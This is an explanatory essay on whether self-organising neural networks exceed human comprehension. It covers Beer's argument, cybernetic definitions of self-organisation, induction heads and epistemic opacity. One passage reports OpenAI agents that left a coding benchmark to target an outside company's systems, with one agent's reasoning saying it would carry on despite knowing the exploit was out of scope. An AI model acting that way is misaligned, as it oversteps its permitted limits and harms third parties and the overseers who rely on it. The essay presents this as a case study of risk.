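# Self-organising neural networks and whether they can become too complex for humans to understand

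## The argument and where it comes from

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. Training sets these strengths, not a programmer. Chatbots, translation programs and the strongest game-playing machines are neural networks, and because nobody designs their inner workings, people have asked for decades whether anybody can understand them. David Beer, a sociologist at the University of York, gave a pessimistic answer in a 2023 essay for The Conversation, *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend*. The essay combines four separate ideas: that these systems organise themselves, that they already exceed human comprehension, that larger ones exceed it further, and that the main goal is a network that adapts itself to whatever environment it encounters.

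### What a neural network is

The basic unit is the neuron, which takes in several numbers and puts out one. Each incoming connection has a number of its own, its weight. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b:

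output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Engineers stack neurons in layers. In 1989 a team under Yann LeCun at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten postal codes. In a network like this, the input layer holds the brightness of each dot in the picture, and the output layer has ten neurons, one per digit. The answer is the digit whose neuron gives the highest number. The layers in between are called "hidden layers" only because they are neither the input nor the output, though Beer finds the name mysterious. Anyone who has the network's file can print out every number in it, but the printout does not explain what the numbers do.

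Training starts from random weights, so at first the outputs are noise. The training program shows the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and boils the difference down to one number, the error. Then it works backwards through the layers and calculates, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise if that weight went up a touch. Researchers call this calculation backpropagation. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

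new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. One such correction has almost no effect, but training consists of an enormous number of them. During the longest stage of a chatbot's training, the "right answer" is the next word, or piece of a word, in a text that someone wrote.

Popular Science's *From the archives* describes an early case. In the 1980s the biophysicist Terrence Sejnowski played an audience the voice of a network in training. It began as babble and, after many repetitions, turned into ten distinct words. Nobody had programmed in any pronunciation rules, and Sejnowski said that the computer had "taught itself to pronounce English text overnight".

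When training ends, the developer usually stops correcting the weights, and the model is then called frozen. A frozen chatbot can still answer differently as a conversation goes on, because its input includes the earlier part of the conversation, but the conversation does not change the weights.

People choose the network's wiring (how many neurons there are and which connect to which), the data, and the training goal, which defines what counts as an error. They don't choose the weights, so they also don't choose the intermediate concepts and procedures the network uses to get from input to output. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than the makers of ordinary software: "you're sort of growing it".

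### Beer's history

Beer makes a historical claim and a forecast, and they need different evidence. The historical claim is that the field has had a "long-held pursuit of the unexplainable", in which people take a more opaque system to be a more advanced one. The forecast is that as AI comes to matter more in people's lives, they will understand less of how it works and why it does what it does. Either claim could be true without the other, because a field's attitude to opacity doesn't determine whether people can understand the systems it builds.

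Beer relies on the recollections of pioneers for the history. Anderson and Rosenfeld interviewed five of them, Jack Cowan, David Rumelhart, Teuvo Kohonen, Carver Mead and Stephen Grossberg, for *Talking Nets* (1998), an oral history of the field.

The earliest story is from 1956, when Cowan, in his early twenties and spending a year in London, went to see a learning machine that Wilfred Taylor had built by hand over several years. It was a "huge bank of apparatus" made of analogue circuits, and it could learn to link things together and retrieve them later. Cowan asked how it worked and got no explanation. He concluded that Taylor "didn't really understand himself what was going on", and said decades later that the published papers didn't make it clear either.

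This is good evidence that a neural network baffled its own maker at the very beginning, but poor evidence that anyone wanted it to. Cowan suspected "something fishy" and spent his career working on the theory that Taylor had done without. In *An Interview with Jack Cowan*, he tells Husbands that by about 1964 he had the beginnings of a mathematics of neural networks, using systems of non-linear differential equations. His doctorate applied statistical mechanics, the physics of how large numbers of parts behave together, to neural networks, and he believes it was the first to do so.

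Also in 1956, four researchers at IBM tested a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that neurons form themselves into linked groups called "cell assemblies". They simulated 69 neurons on one of the company's early computers to see whether such groups would emerge from an unorganised net. According to *Reflections on connectionist modeling* (2023), the simulation did not work the way Hebb had said.

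In 1993, Rumelhart told Anderson and Rosenfeld about the hours he and his colleague James McClelland had spent tinkering with computer models in the late 1970s. "We didn't understand why they worked or why they didn't work", he said, and they couldn't tell which parts were critical. Beer uses this as a second example, alongside Taylor's machine, of a network that seemed to learn from data in ways its makers could not follow.

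The comparison is probably mistaken. From the dates and the description, the models in question look like the interactive activation model, which simulates how people recognise letters and words and did not learn its weights from data. *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition* (McClelland, Mirman and colleagues, 2014) explains that the model's makers assigned every unit by hand to a word, a letter or a feature of a letter, and that a few parameters fixed the weights. Suppose the model gets a four-letter word that begins with W, O and R and ends with a damaged letter that could be K or R. Only WORK is a word, so the unit for WORK becomes more active than its rivals and sends support back down to K, which then suppresses R. Each of these influences is simple, but they all act on one another at once, so it is hard to predict what state the model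 will settle into.

If that identification is right, the story counts against Beer's argument in two ways. First, a network can puzzle its makers without having organised itself, so opacity and self-organisation are separate. Second, the puzzlement did not last, because later versions of the model have an explicit link to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for weighing evidence. In *Remembering David E. Rumelhart (1942-2011)*, McClelland recalls that Rumelhart steered them "to keep things as simple as possible" and later wrote a graphics program to show what a network was computing.

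Kohonen, Mead and Grossberg talk less about mystery than about adaptation. Kohonen, who gave his name to an algorithm called the self-organising map, said in 1993 that a self-organising system "is my dream". He wanted it for a monitoring panel in an aeroplane, nuclear power station or car, on which "you could see immediately what condition the system is in", so his aim was to make such systems easier to understand.

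Mead, a chip designer, said that adaptation "is the whole game", because the real world is "too variable to do anything absolute". In a 1994 *Wired* interview, now in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he similarly said that neural networks "learn from experience rather than from being preprogrammed". In both remarks he wants machines that cope without instructions, and he doesn't address whether anyone can follow what such machines are doing.

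Beer quotes Grossberg on systems that "adapt quickly and stably in real time to a rapidly fluctuating world". The words come from an interview with Anderson and Rosenfeld, where Grossberg is talking about biological systems, and his next sentence is about finding the mathematics "with which to explain" how they do this. Earlier in the interview he recalls working out, as a student, a formula that went on for pages, and dropping the method because the results were "uninterpretable and meaningless". He also says that backpropagation suits problems where learning can be slow and off-line, but that at least as many problems call for fast learning in real time. Today's frozen models learn off-line.

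Beer's book on the same theme, *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking*, quotes the physicist Leon Cooper looking forward to reasoning machines that will help with problems "beyond the capacity of our minds". Here too, the phrase describes the problems rather than the machines, and Cooper expects people and machines to solve those problems together.

The researchers' own accounts therefore give little support to the historical claim that they sought opacity. Those accounts do support a weaker version of the claim. Some researchers built systems first and hoped to understand them later, and several wanted systems that would run with little human supervision, so they tolerated opacity as a drawback.

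### Beer's forecast

The forecast could still be right, but the anecdotes provide little evidence either way. A handful of moments between 1956 and 1993 cannot establish a trend. The networks that baffled people were also tiny, and Taylor's machine should have been easy to understand if size were the main cause of the confusion.

Beer's better argument is that the more layers a network has, the further the input travels and the more it changes before it becomes an answer. Rumelhart's backpropagation networks of the 1980s had one layer between input and output, while current models may have thousands, according to McClelland in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*. But the number of layers measures a network's size, and the essay doesn't show that understanding falls as that number rises. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom the essay quotes, says that the working of such a program can remain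 mysterious "without huge effort", which leaves open what huge effort might achieve.

VandeHei and Allen report that every frontier lab now has a team working out what its own AI is doing, which also counts against the idea that the field prizes mystery. They also report that the labs do not fully understand their models. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques. This is one insider's impression, but it concerns current models and bears directly on the question, so it is stronger evidence here than Taylor's machine.

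### The argument in five steps

Beer never lays the argument out formally. Put in order, and with the gaps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Neural networks organise themselves. People set the wiring, the data and the goal, and the order inside forms during training.
2. The result is already beyond human comprehension.
3. This gets worse with size, so the larger models now under construction will be harder to understand than the ones people already struggle with.
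4. Systems that keep changing themselves would be harder still. A frozen model at least stays put while somebody studies it.
5. Self-adaptation of this kind would be a capability threshold, a point past which a system can do something of a new kind.

Beer argues explicitly for the second and third steps. The fourth and fifth are inferences from the quotations about adaptation, and he might not accept them in this form.

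The steps of the argument support each other less than they seem to. Self-organisation does not by itself make a network incomprehensible, because an order that nobody designed may still be simple. "Beyond human comprehension" might mean that nobody has understood these systems yet or that nobody ever could, which is a much stronger claim. The claim about size compares larger networks with smaller ones, so listing what people don't understand about one large model can't settle it.

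Step 5 is independent of steps 2, 3 and 4. A network that kept learning while in use might do things no frozen model can do and still be small enough for its makers to understand completely, while a frozen model might remain impenetrable for ever without adapting to anything. Someone could therefore consistently accept the threshold and reject everything Beer says about comprehension, or the reverse.

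### Incomprehension as a danger in itself

In another version of the argument, the technology is dangerous because humans do not understand it. According to *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), humans have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk to humanity as a whole.) AI developers instead start with random systems and repeatedly modify them towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Such systems are more likely to have unwanted consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are also powerful.

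This requires much less than step 2. It holds if the builders do not understand the system when they release it, even if someone could work it out with another twenty years of study.

An episode from July 2026 shows why the argument is persuasive, but also complicates it. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI agents given a coding benchmark to solve targeted an outside company's systems instead. This was an unwanted consequence from a powerful system, and OpenAI slowed its most advanced training afterwards. Yet investigators could read in one agent's written reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that the agent meant to carry on regardless. In this case, people could follow a good part of what had happened without understanding the agents' weights, but they had no warning. There was also so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they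 described as often unreliable.

Grace and colleagues list two objections. The first is that technology without understanding may not be so rare, since drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little grasp of mechanism. This is a fair objection to the opening premise, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Poorly understood drugs are tolerable because they are tested, and testing works when people later use the same thing that was tested. A frozen model meets that condition, at least as far as its weights go, but a model that keeps changing its own weights after the tests would not.

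The second objection seems more serious. The argument gives a reason to think AI is riskier than a technology people understand, but it doesn't show how much riskier, and the risk to humanity could still be negligible. To judge the size of the risk, someone has to estimate how often such systems fail and how bad the failures would be, and neither can be inferred just from the fact that nobody understands how the systems work.

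## What self-organisation means and which networks have it

Step 1 of the argument is that neural networks organise themselves. Whether this is true depends on what self-organisation means, and definitions differ even on whether a thermostat counts as self-organising.

### Order without an organiser

In the everyday sense, self-organisation is order that arises from local interactions among many parts, with nobody in charge. A flock of starlings has a shape although each bird responds only to the birds near it. *Emergence* (2025), which compares uses of the idea across the sciences, gives the example of a city whose government has no policy on the price of bread or how much of it bakers should produce. The price still settles into a stable range because bakers and shoppers respond to one another.

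The weak point of this definition is the word "order". The usual measure of order is entropy, H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), where P(s) is the probability that the system is in state s. Entropy is high when all states are about equally likely and low when a few dominate, so falling entropy suggests growing order. But Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, constructed a case where the same change raises entropy for one observer and lowers it for another. A system has four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy rises from 1.72 to 1.97 bits for an observer who tracks all four states, but falls from 1 to 0.97 bits for one who only tells the a's from the b's, because that observer sees a 50–50 split become 40–60.

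Swarms behave in the same way. When scattered, motionless agents start gathering, their positions become more ordered and their velocities less so. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is "a way of observing systems, not an absolute class of systems". That seems a little too strong, since two observers can agree on a description and then get the same answer. Their conclusion does apply to neural networks, though, because someone who looks at single weights may well disagree with someone who looks at what groups of neurons do together about how much order training has produced.

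### Ashby's argument that no machine organises itself

According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), W. Ross Ashby coined the term in 1947 to show that a strictly deterministic machine could still change its own organisation. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), however, he argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can change its own organisation.

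The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, sets out the reasoning. By a machine's organisation Ashby means the rule that takes its present state to its next one:

next state = f(present state)

To organise itself, the machine would have to change its rule, f. If the rule depends on the machine's own state, so that it follows f when cold and g when hot, then "f when cold, g when hot" is a single rule that never changes, and the observer was wrong to think the rule was f. If an outside input x changes the rule, the change is real, but the machine didn't make it. Redrawing the boundary to include x produces a larger machine that again has one fixed rule, so it doesn't organise itself either.

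Ashby accepted one sense of "self-organisation" as harmless. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes him calling the term "perfectly straightforward" when it means that separate parts join up. Ashby rejected the sense of "changing from a bad way of behaving to a good", writing that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." A machine S can only appear to change itself in this way when a second machine x is coupled to it.

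Ashby's homeostat, a machine meant to capture how an organism adapts, has this form. Jeffrey Goldstein explains in an introduction to Ashby's paper that the machine had a few essential variables that had to stay within safe limits. If a change in the surroundings pushed them outside those limits, an upper level of the machine reset the lower level's connections at random. If the new connections worked, the homeostat survived. The lower level could therefore come to cope better, but the upper level made all the changes, following a fixed rule.

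Shalizi objects that this isn't what most people mean by self-organisation. The objection is fair, because a definition that nothing can satisfy can't distinguish a flock of birds from a clock. But the argument is still useful as a reason to look for x. For a neural network in training, S is the network, whose weights fix how it turns inputs into outputs, and x is the training program together with its data. The program's formula for correcting the weights stays the same throughout training. When the developer freezes the model, x is gone and the network's rule for turning inputs into outputs stops changing. A network that kept learning in use would still follow an update rule that somebody wrote beforehand.

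One way to keep the term "self-organising" is to apply it to a system and its environment as a pair. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* credits Heinz von Foerster, another cyberneticist, with the view that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves, and reports that Ashby redefined the term along those lines. On that reading, the self-organising system is the network, its training program and its data together, which is much more than people usually mean by "the network".

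### A definition with a number in it

In *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (2004), Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger complained that scientists still recognised self-organisation by eye, and proposed a way to measure it. They rejected entropy as the measure because some very cold physical systems have extremely low entropy but no discernible organisation. Their alternative is based on how much one needs to know about a system's past to predict its future as well as possible.

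Imagine a grid of cells that change colour. For one cell at one moment, write l⁻ for everything in the past that could have influenced it, and l⁺ for everything in the future that it could influence. Many different pasts give the same odds for the future. A forecaster has no reason to tell these pasts apart, so they can all go into one group, which Shalizi and colleagues call a causal state. Write ε(l⁻) for the group that the past l⁻ belongs to. The statistical complexity of the system is then

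C = I[ε(l⁻); l⁻]

where I[x; y] is the amount of information, in bits, that y carries about x. In practice C is the number of bits needed to record which causal state a cell is in. With four equally likely causal states it is 2 bits, and with sixteen it is 4.

C is zero at both extremes. If the colours are pure noise, every past gives the same odds for what comes next, so there is only one group. If all the cells stay one colour forever, there is only one past, and so again only one group. C is high only for patterns in between, where the details of the past affect what comes next.

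Under this definition, a system has organised between two times if C has risen. It has self-organised if C has risen and outside agents did not cause all of the rise.

Shalizi and colleagues tried this on a 300-by-300 grid with four colours in a cycle. A cell moves on to the next colour when at least T of its neighbours already have it. From a random start, T = 1 produces small local oscillations, T = 2 rotating spirals, T = 3 a kind of turbulence, and T = 4 static blocks of solid colour. Over 30 runs of each, C rose and then levelled off in all four cases. It ended highest for the spirals and second highest for the turbulence, which matches how people rank the pictures by eye. The grid is a toy system with no outside input, so C may not match intuition in other systems.

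The second condition is much harder to check when the system receives input. For structured input, the three researchers say they "need, but lack" a way to work out how much of the rise in C is due to the input. One of their suggestions is to replace the input with statistically similar noise and see how much C still changes. The related paper *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* also leaves this problem unsolved. The problem matters a lot here because language models are trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, which is highly structured.

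### Kohonen's map

Teuvo Kohonen's algorithm, the self-organising map, has the word in its name and is small enough to do by hand. It consists of units in a row or a grid. Each unit has weights that place it somewhere among the data, and with one-dimensional data that is a single number. There are no right answers, and the program calculates no error. For each input x it does two things:

1. It finds the unit whose weight is closest to x, the winner.
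2. It moves the winner and the winner's neighbours in the row towards x, by w ← w + (rate)(neighbourhood)(x − w).

The neighbourhood factor is 1 for the winning unit and smaller for units further from it along the row. Researchers call this method competitive learning because the units compete for each input.

Take three units in a row with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and an input of 0.6. The distances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so the middle unit wins. Let the rate be 0.5 and the neighbourhood factor 0.5 for the units on either side:

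- first unit: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.30
- middle unit: 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55
- last unit: 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.825

The program repeats this for many inputs, gradually shrinking the rate and the neighbourhood. Even if the weights start out jumbled, adjacent units in the row tend to end up with similar weights, and more units settle where the inputs are dense.

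The neighbourhood factor produces this order. Without it, only the winner would move, and the units would spread out over the data in no particular sequence. The order is partly designed, because Kohonen wrote that factor into the algorithm, but he did not specify where each unit should end up. That depends on the inputs and the pull of units on their neighbours. The process is also not purely local, since finding the winner means comparing every unit with the input.

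### A thermostat, a crystal and a market

No machine is self-organising in Ashby's strict sense, so that sense can't be used to distinguish between machines. By his looser remarks, nearly everything is self-organising. In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces, he writes that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". By that standard a thermostat is self-organising, because it brings a room to one temperature out of many.

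The other two definitions rightly exclude the thermostat. It has hardly any parts to interact, and somebody chose the target temperature in advance. It also seems to reduce statistical complexity rather than increase it, because a perfect thermostat would replace a temperature that drifts with the weather with a constant one, for which C is zero. Berrisford calls this self-regulation, which is a better name for it.

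A crystal growing in a liquid is a textbook case of order from local interactions, since each molecule settles against the ones already in place. Some biologists would still call this self-assembly rather than self-organisation. *Control of genes by self-organizing multicellular interaction networks* (2026) distinguishes self-assembly, whose patterns are inevitable and then persist, from self-organisation, whose patterns depend on circumstances, need a supply of energy and eventually disappear. A perfect crystal also has low statistical complexity, because it repeats itself and there is little to remember about its past, although its complexity may well be higher while it is still growing.

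Trained networks don't fit either category in the biologists' distinction. Their order depends on circumstances and takes a lot of energy to form, but once a model is frozen, its weights stay unchanged for as long as the disk storing them lasts.

The bread market easily meets the everyday definition of self-organisation. Nobody can say whether it meets the measurable one, because its inputs (harvests, wages and fuel prices) are already structured, and some of the order in bread prices comes from the seasons.

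We can run the noise test on Kohonen's map, which we can't do with the market. When its inputs are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the units still tend to line up in sequence, so the algorithm produces that ordering. If the units bunch up around 0.3 when the map runs on real data, the bunching comes from the data.

### The hard case: gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual name for training by small corrections to the weights, and language models learn this way. Does the resulting order come from local interactions? The correction to a single weight is

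change = −(rate) × (activity of the sending neuron) × (error share of the receiving neuron)

The activity is local, like the position of the next starling, but the error share depends on every layer between the receiving neuron and the output. It measures how much the final error would change if that neuron's total went up slightly. So a single number, the whole network's error on the next word, drives the changes to every weight, and a flock has no equivalent. Language models therefore do not organise themselves under a definition that requires purely local interactions.

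The error, however, measures only how good the network's guess at the next word was, and does not specify which neurons should do what. The established name for this middle position is "guided self-organization", which *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* describes as research into ways to design a system's dynamics so that it ends up with particular outcomes. Gradient descent is closer to this than to either the flock or the thermostat.

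### Induction heads

The best-studied example of order appearing during training is a circuit that continues repeated patterns. Most of today's language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. An attention head determines how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one. In this circuit, an attention head called an induction head picks out what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability that it will come next. For example, if a text mentions Odile Farrant and the word "Odile" later appears again, the induction head makes "Farrant" more likely.

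This takes two heads in different layers, and no programmer wrote what they do. The head in the earlier layer adds to each word information about the word before it, so "Farrant" is marked as coming after "Odile". The head in the later layer compares the current word, "Odile", with that information, finds "Farrant", and passes it on to the prediction.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) found that these circuits form abruptly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the sequence. Early in training, a model predicts words from their frequency and gains nothing from having seen a phrase before. Induction heads then form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training, in the models Olsson and colleagues studied. Over the same period, the model gets sharply better at using earlier text to predict later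 text, and its training error curve shows a small bump.

Olsson and colleagues looked for a trigger outside the network. They found no planned change in step size or other training settings that coincided with the window, and the same thing happened in some small models they trained on a different dataset. A sudden run of special training examples would be another outside cause, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested for it. The examples that did most to build induction heads were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from an earlier or later stage worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the critical window, and the heads kept developing even with 95% of the examples in that window masked. The change was therefore sudden even though the input was steady, as one would expect if the suddenness comes from the network's own dynamics. This is probably the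 strongest evidence for the "self" in step 1.

Choices made outside the network still affect whether and when the circuit forms. The wiring has to allow it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that induction heads form very early in models of any size, provided there are several heads and at least two layers. The data affect the timing. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared models with about a billion active weights and found that the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens on one dataset and about 6 billion on another. The error signal can determine whether the circuit forms at all. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment on a very small language model in which researchers could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads by changing how much each token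 counted towards the error. The paper's method leaves chosen tokens out of the error, which suppresses the kind of copying induction heads do in models of 1 and 2.8 billion weights.

Attention patterns also don't always form suddenly. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracks a second pattern, in which heads come to direct much of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. This pattern appears ten to twenty times later than the induction circuit, sharply in one model and gradually in the others.

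The shared timing doesn't show that the circuit caused the change, so Olsson and colleagues altered the wiring to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from earlier text that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the change came sooner. This makes it much more likely that the circuit is responsible.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that order nobody designed can be simple. In a stripped-down transformer trained on an artificial task, 19 numbers describe everything that training changed. Only three of them grew large, and together those three form an induction head. When the researchers trained only those three, the head emerged just as before, if anything slightly faster. A real language model is far messier.

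The closest experiment to a noise test on a transformer comes from vision research. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across an animal's retina, although there is nothing to see. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on simulated waves of this kind. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later layers to shapes, as in newborn visual systems, without training on any pictures of objects. But the waves have some structure of their own, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the network's contribution from the input's.

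### Attempts to measure it in language models

Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, set out to put a number on self-organisation in language models. They treat a model as a map of neurons in which a strong connection, positive or negative, counts as a short distance. Around each neuron they draw a circle, widen it and record how fast the number of neurons inside grows. From these growth rates they extract two quantities: w, how much the pattern varies from one neuron to another, and α₀, how irregular the typical pattern is. Their score after t steps of training is

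E = (w(t) / w(0)) × log(α₀(0) / α₀(t))

E is positive if the network has become more regular than it was at the start, and growing variety multiplies it.

They applied this to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. In models with more than 100 million weights, regularity increased until about step 35,000 and then levelled off. In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, it did not increase, even though that model also learned by gradient descent from text. If this is the right measure, then gradient descent does not guarantee self-organisation, and a network has to be big enough.

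It is less clear whether E is the right measure. Xiao and colleagues support it by showing that E rises along with the model's scores on several tests, but almost everything rises together during training, and scores on two other tests only fluctuated. The formula also has no term for outside causes, so by the standard of Shalizi and colleagues it could at best show that a network has become organised, but not whether the network organised itself.

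In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) call artificial networks self-organising. They followed a small three-layer network as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. Within about ten steps, its neurons began to rise and fall together. By about step 100 these correlations linked much of the network, and by the end of training they had shrunk to a smaller, tighter group of neurons. This spread and contraction becomes weaker in larger networks, so there is little reason to expect it in a language model.

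A November 2026 study avoids the word but measures something closer to it. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, asked whether the layers of a language model really work together or just make separate small edits, one after another. Write F with a list of layers for the result of running only those layers and skipping the rest. For two layers i and j, the joint part is

U = F(i, j) − F(i) − F(j) + F(none)

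This is what the two layers produce together that neither accounts for alone. For bigger groups, the same kind of subtraction removes everything that smaller groups explain. Kim and Lim then divide the size of U by the size of the change that the last layer in the group actually makes.

In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, this ratio rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. It rose in all seven models Kim and Lim examined, which came from three different families, and for every group size from two to six. Deleting the joint part made the models' predictions worse than deleting a random change of the same size did, in every case.

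At the start of training, the layers barely depend on one another in larger groups, but by the end they depend on one another heavily. If self-organisation means order that forms through interactions among parts, this is good evidence that language models have it. It is better evidence than E because the experimenters intervened and saw the effect. It still doesn't show how much of the order comes from the network and how much from the text. Training the same network on scrambled text and comparing the results would be one way to start finding out.

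### In what sense step 1 is true

Step 1 holds if "organise themselves" means that a network's parts adjust to one another and form order that no person specified. Induction heads are a clear example. However, people guide the process through an error signal that reaches every weight, and they can stop a particular circuit from forming by changing that signal. Step 1 also applies only to training. A chatbot whose weights are frozen no longer organises itself, unlike the systems that Kohonen and Grossberg hoped for.

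The claim that the network organises itself without outside help is false, for the reason Ashby gave. A measurable share of the order may well come from the network rather than the text, but there is not yet an accepted way to measure that share in a language model.

Ashby's x, the rule that changes the weights, is the part of the process that people understand best. Engineers wrote it, and it fits on one line. If large networks are beyond human comprehension, as step 2 holds, the difficulty must lie in what the rule produces when it runs on so much text.

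## What it would mean for a system to be beyond human comprehension

Step 2 of the argument is that trained networks are already beyond human comprehension. People use that phrase for several conditions, and a network can meet one without meeting the others.

### What exactly is missing

Sometimes people can't understand a system because they lack access to it. Anyone who uses a chatbot through a website sees only the text that goes in and out, while the company that runs it can read every weight. In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany told an audience that modern AI systems are black boxes and that nobody fully understands how they work. Henry (2026), an amateur researcher who was in the audience, objects in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that this merges two claims. Henry agrees that nobody fully understands the systems. But a person who has a model's weights can read its internal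 state layer by layer, so the model isn't a black box to that person.

Researchers can have detailed data about a system without being able to explain it. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that with an artificial network, researchers also know the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and every training example. They still have to decide what would count as understanding the network.

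People can also understand how a network learns without understanding what it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do in an ordinary course. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and the people who built it can't say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by listing the weights.

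Predicting what a system will do is different from understanding how it works. A driver can know that the brake pedal will slow the car without knowing anything about hydraulics, and a meteorologist who knows the physics of the air still can't say whether it will rain in six weeks. Some remedies for unpredictability, such as testing, therefore do nothing to explain how a system works.

"Human comprehension" could mean what one person can understand, or what everyone can understand together with the help of computers. Probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but people still generally consider airliners comprehensible.

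### Humphreys on opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definitions in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X could never know them all, "given the nature of X". Humphreys thought most computer simulations were opaque because no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand so many computations at such speed.

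Under these definitions, a neural network is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. Crooked Timber (2026) adds a time limit by asking whether the responsible person can survey the steps "in a timely manner". A loan decision may then be opaque to a bank clerk who has five minutes to check it but not to a researcher who has five years. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which also seems right, since a person may know most but not all of what matters.

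The word that does most of the work is "relevant". If every multiplication inside a network is relevant, then large networks are essentially opaque to everyone, but so is the payroll program of a large company. If only the steps that explain the answer are relevant, the question is open again. Humphreys says that relevance depends on the kind of process, and even on the person, because one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. The definition therefore can't settle step 2 by itself. (It may have other faults. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers it too narrow.)

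Two critics had suggested that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that people can now solve only by simulation. Humphreys concedes that the opacity between model and application "would disappear" if they did. Better mathematics would have removed it without any change in human nature, so it is easy to mistake a gap in present knowledge for a permanent limit of the human mind.

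### A lifetime of reading

One might think that sheer size settles the matter. Take a model with 27 billion weights, which is far from the largest, and store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB

Now take a person who reads for eight hours a day, every day for sixty years, at 250 words a minute and 6 bytes a word (five letters and a space):

60 × 365 × 8 × 60 × 250 × 6 bytes ≈ 16 GB

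Reading the file would take more than three such lifetimes, or about ten if each weight takes as long to read as a word, and the reader would learn nothing useful from it.

Understanding a large network therefore has to mean compressing it into a description short enough for people to hold in mind and accurate enough to answer their questions. Lillicrap and Kording take the same view, at least for understanding as humans have so far achieved it. They give the example of noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games, although three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Go, by their rough count, has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, and centuries of instruction books haven't reduced good play to a short list of rules. Any small set of rules for Go leaves out others that matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system that is good at many human tasks to be harder to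 compress than one that only plays Go.

### Thompson's circuit

However, a short description is not enough to make a system comprehensible. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit occupied a corner of a reconfigurable chip, whose connections depend on a string of bits that the user loads. The string was 1,800 bits long, according to *evolvable hardware*, an engineer's recollection of the work. Thompson's program started with random strings, tried each on the actual chip, and bred new strings from those that did best. After about 3,500 rounds the circuit worked well.

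Thompson's evolved circuit used a 10-by-10 array of cells, of which only 32 were needed, according to Science Frontiers (1998). Some of those 32 had no normal wiring to the others, yet the circuit performed worse when they were held at a constant value. Thompson admitted to having no idea how it worked and wondered whether the cells were influencing each other electromagnetically. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) explains that evolution was free to go beyond conventional design.

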